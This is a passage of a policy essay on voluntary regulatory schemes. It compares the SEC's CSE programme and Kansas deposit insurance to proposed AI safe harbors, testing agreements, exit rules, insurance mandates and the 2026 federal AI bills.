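| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
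| Average | 29.1 | 21.0 | 23.6 | 25.7 | 30.6 |

Three of the four had more leverage in 1998 than in 2006. Their average leverage ratio rose by about 2.6 points in 2004, when the SEC had approved at most one or two of them, and by only 2.1 points over the next two years. The big jump came in 2007, and it is hard to interpret because both losses and new borrowing raise the ratio. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of equity has a ratio of 25. If it loses $1 billion, the ratio rises to 33, although the bank has borrowed nothing more.

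SEC staff told GAO that the broker-dealers could have used their smaller haircuts to take bigger positions but generally did not. The staff said most of the firms' borrowing financed customers' trades and carried little market risk. Officials at one former member said their firm had joined to gain another way to measure its capital, and that market conditions and business opportunities probably explained its later rise in leverage. Both the staff and the officials had reasons to play down the relief, but the figures up to 2006 broadly fit their account.

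Relief could also have changed which assets the banks held without changing how much they borrowed. The SEC did not remove a cap on their total borrowing. But a bank whose model found little risk in mortgage securities could hold them with less capital, and members could apply to use models even for securities that were hard to sell. However, Bear Stearns had been building up its mortgage holdings for years before it joined, and SEC staff still required full deductions from capital for some of the riskiest mortgage assets. It is still uncertain whether the relief encouraged the banks to hold riskier assets, partly because nobody can observe what the same banks would have done without it.

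### Selection, weak supervision or easy exit

Adverse selection explains little of what went wrong. The programme attracted five huge banks whose collapse could endanger the financial system, and a supervisor should want to oversee such firms. The SEC Office of Inspector General warned that several other large groups had no group-wide regulator. Most could not have met the entry conditions, and the rest had chosen not to apply. But the programme's failure occurred among the banks that had joined.

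SEC Chairman Cox blamed the programme's voluntary design, saying in the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's perceived mandate. In a memo to the Inspector General, he added that Congress had never given the SEC explicit authority to make parent companies report their capital, keep enough cash or limit their borrowing. Cox closed the programme that month, after Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had won approval to come under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

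If companies can leave easily, the value of the relief limits what a supervisor can ask of them, even after they have joined. A bank told to give up a profitable mortgage business will leave if the business earns more than membership is worth. The division told the auditors that the banks' right to opt out created tension whenever it wanted to impose tougher requirements.

However, the auditors did not report that any bank had threatened to leave. A bank that left would have lost its smaller haircuts and perhaps its acceptance in Europe, and leaving in 2007 might have frightened its lenders. The staff could also win changes when they pressed for them. GAO found that reviews across the five banks led four to modify their capital calculations. After Bear Stearns collapsed, the staff worked with the remaining members to increase their cash reserves and arrange longer loans, without any new legal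 power. Banks were more frightened by then, so the same pressure might not have worked in 2006.

The division's record with a compulsory programme suggests that voluntary membership was not the main problem. Separate SEC rules required certain large broker-dealers to file information about their parent companies and affiliates. Nearly a third of those firms failed to file, and the division did not enforce the requirement. It studied the filings of only six of 146 firms in depth. Cox also had an obvious reason to blame a lack of powers rather than the agency's use of the powers it had.

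Weak supervision is therefore the best-supported explanation. A lack of authority probably made the supervision weaker, since the auditors found that staff behaved as if they had no mandate to demand more capital from a bank whose ratio was above 10 per cent. The banks' freedom to leave may have discouraged staff further, but the evidence for this comes mainly from officials explaining a failure after the event.

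### Riskier banks and deposit insurance in Kansas

The SEC's programme had too few eligible outsiders to show which kinds of bank volunteer. Deposit insurance in Kansas offers a better test. Eight American states set up insurance for bank deposits between 1907 and the early 1920s. Kansas ran its scheme from 1909 to 1929 and let each bank decide whether to join. Critics had objected that deposit insurance would force conservative banks to protect the depositors of reckless ones. Voluntary membership answered that objection, and the state added rules to limit risk-taking by members.

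*Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?* (Wheelock and Kumbhakar, 1995) studied which banks joined a voluntary deposit insurance system. Simply comparing insured and uninsured banks would mix adverse selection with moral hazard. Suppose insured banks hold $8 of capital to absorb losses for every $100 of assets, and uninsured banks hold $15. If the insured banks already held only $10 before they joined, $5 of the $7 gap reflects which banks joined (adverse selection), and the other $2 may be a result of joining (moral hazard).

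Looking at which banks joined at the start of the scheme helps to separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because insurance cannot have influenced what banks did before it existed. Wheelock and Kumbhakar found that risk-prone banks were the most likely to join then. They also used a simultaneous-equations model to estimate together how a bank's riskiness affected its membership and how membership affected its riskiness. Over a ten-year period they found both adverse selection and moral hazard, so the rules against risk-taking had not prevented either problem.

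Without deposit insurance, a reckless bank has to persuade depositors that their savings are safe. Insurance lets it offer the same security as a careful bank. The careful bank gains little from insurance and helps to pay for other banks' failures.

Failure rates also suggest adverse selection, but they are weaker evidence. *Regulation and Bank Failures*, a 1991 study of Kansas in the 1920s, found that banks failed most often in the counties where farming was in the worst trouble and where insurance membership was highest. Kansas did not allow banks to open branches, so each depended on its local economy. A farm slump could have ruined many insured banks even if they were no more reckless than uninsured banks.

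Texas made insurance compulsory for its state-chartered banks but let each choose between a common guaranty fund and a policy of its own. The banks that bought their own policies were less risk-prone and generally stronger than those in the fund. Making insurance compulsory therefore does not end adverse selection if members can still choose among terms.

### From banks to AI developers

Kansas's deposit insurance is the better guide to a scheme whose main attraction is legal protection. When an insured Kansas bank failed, the other members shared the loss, so careful banks had a reason to stay out or insist on strict rules. But under an AI safe harbor, the people harmed would bear the loss, so careful developers would have less reason than careful banks to object to reckless members, except where a scandal would damage everyone's reputation.

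The SEC's programme is the better guide to the testing schemes now in force. It attracted some of the largest and most dangerous firms it could have recruited, but high participation did not make its oversight effective. By May 2026, five of the seven large American AI developers had testing agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre. That figure is little help in judging whether the centre has enough staff, whether it finishes its evaluations before a release, or what happens after a bad result.

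The SEC also relied on its members to measure their own risk. According to Kyle, Bear Stearns' models did not properly reflect falling house prices or rising defaults until it was too late. AI developers that signed the Seoul commitments likewise decide for themselves which risks would be intolerable and how to test for them. A developer could follow its own framework and still miss the most important danger, just as Bear Stearns passed a cash test that did not cover the kind of failure it suffered.

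Exit could cause more trouble in AI than it did in banking, because the cost of meeting a standard may jump when a new model turns out to have a dangerous ability. In the five-developer example, if evaluators find a flaw that would cost the careless large lab another $30 million a year to fix, the lab will be better off leaving. Risk coverage then falls to about 5 per cent just when testing has found a problem. Evaluators who expect this may ask for less, and the agency may prefer a cooperative member with a known problem to an outsider it cannot examine.

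Leaving may harm a large American developer, since officials can still delay its products or restrict its exports. But whereas a bank that left the SEC's programme would have remained under the ordinary rules for broker-dealers, a developer that left the American government's testing would have no equivalent federal safety regulator. It would be subject only to state laws and, if it sold models in the EU, the EU's rules. The scheme's own terms would have to set any notice period or penalty for leaving.

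Secrecy makes weak supervision harder to notice. The SEC promised to keep members' information confidential as far as the law allowed, because banks might otherwise have hesitated to join. The same promise attracts AI developers by limiting the harm that inspectors' findings could do to them. But the SEC's unfinished inspections and neglected warnings came to light in an audit six months after Bear Stearns collapsed, and even the published version had passages blacked out.

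## Designs that change who joins

A government that is unhappy with who has joined its scheme can change the terms. Most available designs change one of the benefits or burdens in the entry condition, and others add a disadvantage to staying out.

### Making it expensive to stay out

Suppose a developer outside the scheme loses $5 million a year, perhaps because government departments buy only from members. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have had a similar effect by offering participants easier access to government contracts. In the five-developer example, the start-up stayed out because joining cost it $4.5 million and the relief was worth only $0.8 million. Joining now also saves it $5 million, so it joins, which raises risk coverage from 32 to 58 per cent. The foreign lab and the open-weight lab still stay out.

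The table gives the yearly loss that would bring in each developer, with the original relief (80 per cent of liability) and with none.

| Developer | Expected harm | Loss needed, with relief | Loss needed, without relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful large lab | $10m | None | Over $5m |
| Careless large lab | $50m | None | Over $23m |
| Start-up | $50m | Over $3.7m | Over $4.5m |
| Foreign lab | $50m | Over $13m | Over $13m |
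| Open-weight lab | $30m | Over $39m | Over $63m |

With no legal relief, a loss of $24 million would lead every developer except the open-weight lab to join. Injured people would also keep claims worth about $49 million a year on average that they would have lost under the original relief.

A ban on selling to American agencies puts little pressure on companies with no such sales to lose, such as a foreign lab with no American customers or a start-up without a product. The ban may also hurt the government, because a department that relies on one developer's model will find it hard to stop buying it when that developer leaves the scheme.

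The prospect of a law can also make staying out expensive. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that negotiates pollution cuts with a company while legislators may impose controls if the talks fail. The company agrees because it expects the law to cost it more. The size of the cuts depends on how likely the law is and which side has more bargaining power, so the agreement can turn out well or badly for the environment.

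If the careless lab sees a 40 per cent chance of a law that would cost it $60 million a year, its expected cost is $24 million, slightly more than the $23 million it would pay to join a scheme without relief. But it will join only if joining would prevent the law, and legislators usually regulate a whole industry. If its refusal raises the chance of a law only from 10 to 20 per cent, joining saves it an expected $6 million a year, so it stays out. This is free riding again, though it should be milder among six AI companies than among 1,500 chemical firms because a missing company is easier to notice.

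The threat also has to be believable, and in the autumn of 2026 Congress gave companies little to fear. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week the Senate blocked a Republican's "kill switch" bill, the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The signatories probably had more reason to worry about officials who could delay a product than about Congress.

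### Relief that depends on results

An agency that offers only one standard must either ask little or lose members. When the demanding standard in the example cost the careless lab $45 million, the lab left and risk coverage fell to about 5 per cent. The agency could avoid this by offering two levels of relief, such as relief from 80 per cent of liability for meeting the demanding standard and 55 per cent for meeting the ordinary one. The careless lab would choose the ordinary standard, because it would gain $4.5 million a year under that standard but lose $8 million under the demanding one. If the demanding standard cost the careful lab $4 million, that lab would do slightly better by choosing it. Coverage would stay at 32 per cent, and the agency would learn something about each lab from its choice, as insurers do in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model.

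An agency that wants to inspect the careless lab most closely could offer 60 per cent relief on ordinary terms and 95 per cent to any lab that lets inspectors work inside the company all year. Suppose the resident inspectors would cost the careful lab $4 million in staff time and the careless lab $10 million, because they would find more to fix there. The extra relief is worth $3.5 million to the careful lab, which declines, and $17.5 million to the careless lab, which accepts. The most dangerous member then gets almost complete immunity along with the most scrutiny. The arrangement could also fail, because the careless lab would go back to ordinary terms if customers took its choice as an admission of danger and withdrew more than $7.5 million of business.

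Both versions need a measurement that a developer cannot easily game. AI evaluators mostly have tests of what a model can do and how often it refuses, and a developer that knew which tests determined its relief could train for them. The tests would at least have to include questions the developer had never seen, as some of CAISI's did. None of the bargains proposed since 2025 ties the amount of relief to test results. Ball's closest idea is to vary protection with the size of the harm.

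### Closing the exit

A developer would be most tempted to leave a scheme just after a bad test result. If evaluators found a flaw that would cost the careless lab another $30 million a year to fix, the lab would save $13 million a year by leaving.

An exit fee above that amount would keep the lab in. The scheme could also withdraw a departing member's protection for harm that happened while it belonged. If about a year's worth of claims had not yet reached the courts, leaving would cost the careless lab an extra $40 million on average. This would put pressure on the developer that wants to leave, unlike Ball's rule that all of a certifier's clients lose protection when the certifier loses its licence, which puts pressure on certifiers.

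Restricting members' ability to leave makes joining less attractive, but perhaps by less than one would expect. The careless lab gains $17 million a year from membership when it has no serious flaw. If it could not leave, it would still join unless it thought the chance of a flaw that would cost $30 million to repair was above about 57 per cent. The rule therefore deters developers that already suspect something is badly wrong. That is useful if membership is meant to reassure customers, but a drawback if the aim is to give evaluators access to dangerous models.

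A commitment of several years is a lot to ask of developers when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. An agency could instead ask them to commit one model at a time. Once a developer submitted a model, it could not withdraw that model until testing was over and it had fixed any problems found.

### Penalties only for those who promise

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, found that punishing only companies that join and then break their commitments can work better than punishing everyone who takes risks, even though it seems to reward companies that never join.

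In one model, two developers race for a large prize. At each step, each developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves *v* times as fast. If both finish together, they split the prize. Skipping precautions carries a probability *q* of a disaster in which the developer that skipped them loses all its gains.

The running costs and profits are small compared with the prize, so the outcome depends mostly on *v* and *q*. In the time two careful developers take to share one prize, two reckless ones could share *v* prizes. Recklessness is therefore better for the pair when (1 − *q*) × *v* is greater than 1, which means *q* is below 1 − 1/*v*. But a reckless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so recklessness spreads whenever *q* is below 1 − 1/(3*v*). With *v* at 1.5, the value Han and colleagues mostly used, those limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between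 them, developers choose recklessness even though both would be better off careful. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety unprompted.

Han and colleagues modeled 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well, and calculated how often each strategy would prevail. Before a race, two developers can agree to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both accept, and a developer that breaks it suffers a penalty that slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without penalty.

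When penalties for all risk-taking were strong and easy to impose, developers took precautions even where the risk was low and speed would have been better for everybody. When the penalties were less efficient, many developers in the middle range still skipped precautions. Voluntary agreements with penalties for cheats reduced both problems, whether a rival or an outside institution imposed the penalty. Some cheats survived where punishing them was a heavy burden on the rival.

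In the middle range, the agreements work partly because developers willing to sign drop their own precautions when racing one that refuses, so refusing gives no advantage. That would be an alarming policy for real AI companies, but Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where the willing developers keep their precautions regardless.

The larger problem is that, in the model, a risk-taker that causes a disaster loses its own gains but harms nobody else. If each disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, recklessness would be good for society only if the risk was below about 3 per cent, not 33, and there would be far less reason to leave refusers alone. The model's case for penalising members that cheat is much stronger, and it applies to the September accord, which has no penalties.

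### Compulsory insurance

The designs discussed so far do little about a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Compulsory insurance could do more, because the company would have to pay a premium every year for a risk it would otherwise ignore.

Suppose every developer must carry $150 million of cover, and meeting the scheme's standard would cut the start-up's yearly chance of causing harm from 5 to 1 per cent. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the fair premium falls from $7.5 million to $1.5 million. The $6 million saving is more than the $4.5 million it costs to join, so the start-up joins even without legal relief. Some start-ups with $20 million in assets would close instead. The foreign lab would presumably ignore the requirement.

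This works only if the insurer can tell a careful start-up from a careless one. If it charges both the same, joining saves nothing, and the policy protects a careless company from the consequences. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs this moral hazard against the insurer's efforts to limit it. Insurers can make customers bear the first part of a loss, price each one separately, monitor them, set conditions for cover, and refuse claims after gross negligence. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter rules. Others have underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

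The article finds that insurers can help most with rare catastrophes that hurt other people, and less with small risks and faults that hurt customers, which market pressure already helps to limit. It therefore recommends a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Developers would not be allowed to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The article expects little of this to happen without government action. Its author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the conclusions but did not fund the research.

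An insurer owned and run by its handful of customers would have a strong reason to inspect them, because each would pay for the others' accidents. But it would have very few accidents from which to calculate premiums.

### A mandatory floor

A mandatory floor, a minimum set of duties for every developer, removes the choice of whether to join. In the five-developer example, it would apply to every lab the courts can reach, and so cover 74 per cent of the expected harm. Several bills in Congress in 2026 would have created such a floor.

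Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed verifier to audit them, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The testing centre then called CAISI would license the verifiers. Nobody could sue a verifier for losses caused by a model it had audited. This reversed Ball's plan, which gave developers immunity and threatened certifiers with ruin, and it removed one reason for verifiers to be strict.

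The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that it would turn the existing state floor into a "federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

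In July the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill sorts developers into groups by size, and each group also has the duties of the groups below it.

| Group | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
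| Large | Also has revenue above $50m and has spent at least $1bn on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of such spending | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, the careless large lab would owe as much in 23 days as joining the original scheme cost it in a year. The start-up would run out of assets in 20 days, after which larger fines would not deter it further.

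The minimum requirements would still miss some developers, as opt-in oversight does. A laboratory that spends billions but has no revenue would stay in the lowest group and avoid the audit. A developer that reached the same abilities with less computation would not be in any group, and the new under secretary in charge could raise the thresholds but, according to the summary, could not lower them. The definition of a developer covers foreign companies, but collecting fines from them could be difficult.

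Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the company could challenge either. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so companies would gain predictability and officials would lose some of the informal leverage that now brings companies into voluntary schemes. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

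Senators were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. But nobody had published a text, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. By 29 September the talks had stopped, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

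Backers of bills that do not pass by early January 2027 would have to start again. Democrats have already set out alternatives. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the party's senior member on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers. Easier lawsuits would also change the voluntary bargain, because a wealthy developer would accept more oversight in return for relief from liability if harm led to successful claims more often.

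### Where to put the floor

A badly placed minimum safety standard can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. The developer decides how much safety to build in, the specialist adds more, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the finished product's safety.

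The effect appears in a simple numerical example. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.75. Suppose a law then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9 but requires nothing of the developer. The developer can choose to add nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway and still makes a small profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, and the product is less safe than without the law.

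Duties on both companies avoid this. If the developer must add at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, the product is safer and each company makes 0.84, which is better than either did unregulated. Each would have liked the other to invest more, and the law guarantees it. (The example fixes the split of revenue. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over it, and found that the backfiring persists across a wide range of settings.)

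The result depends on the developer already having invested in safety. Where customers pay little for protection against harm to strangers, as with help in making weapons, there may be little investment to lose. The result therefore does not show that a weak rule on frontier developers is worse than no rule. It does raise doubt about the June draft, which would have displaced state laws on developing AI models but kept state laws on using them. Developers below the $500 million line would have had only light federal duties, and most of the remaining rules would have fallen on their customers.

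### What a voluntary tier could still do

An opt-in regime would still be useful alongside minimum requirements like the FRONTIER Act's. The bill's summary lists audits, reports and verifiers, but no duty to give government evaluators a model before release or a version with its safeguards removed. CAISSI gets both through agreements. Companies too small for the audit rules might also want an agreement. CAISSI can test models with published weights without consent, so for those models the voluntary part would be testing before publication.

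The floor would also change who volunteers. Suppose it already makes every developer pay the $3 million fixed cost. The original standard would then cost an extra $2 million for the careful lab, $1.5 million for the start-up and $20 million for the careless lab. Goodwill worth $2.5 million a year would attract the careful lab and the start-up but not the careless lab. Unlike today, that selection would be harmless, because the careless lab would still be audited. The EU has roughly this structure, with an optional code of practice on top of binding duties.

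If the reward for joining the upper tier were an exemption from the baseline requirements, developers that expected a bad audit would gain most from joining, because they could skip the audit.

Reports required under a mandatory baseline would also supply some of the data that economists had for the chemical industry but still lack for AI. If every frontier developer had to report serious incidents, researchers could eventually compare the developers that volunteer for oversight with those that don't.

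### The case for starting with volunteers

Voluntary schemes are quick. CAISI signed up three more developers in May 2026, and officials finished the hacking tests under the June order by August. The House bills had still not received a floor vote by mid-September.

Opt-in schemes also let officials learn before they legislate. Han and colleagues point to the old problem that nobody can predict a technology's effects until people use it widely, by which time it is hard to control. Evaluators who have tested volunteers' models know more about what a compulsory test should contain, although they have learned it only from companies willing to let them in. Volunteers' disclosures can influence legislators too. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's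 hacking abilities motivated her to back it.

Voluntary standards can also become law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, the Seoul commitments spread the idea, and the FRONTIER Act would make frameworks compulsory for large developers. Similarly, Ball and the sponsors of California's SB 813 proposed licensed private verifiers as an option in 2025, and the federal bills would require them, using California's term, "independent verification organizations". IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* traces the idea of a compulsory audit to a different source, the bill that Illinois passed shortly before the June draft.

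A standard that spreads this way may suit the companies that wrote it. Voluntary accords can also slow legislation, because opponents of a bill can cite them. Neither danger depends much on who joins, but the harm from attracting the wrong members depends on what the scheme offers. A testing programme without legal relief that recruits only careful companies wastes some of its evaluators' time, whereas a scheme that gives careless companies immunity leaves the people they injure to bear the losses. The argument for starting with an imperfect membership is therefore much stronger for testing agreements than for safe harbors. An agency that wanted to try a safe harbor could give it an expiry date, so that legislators had to look at who had joined before renewing it.
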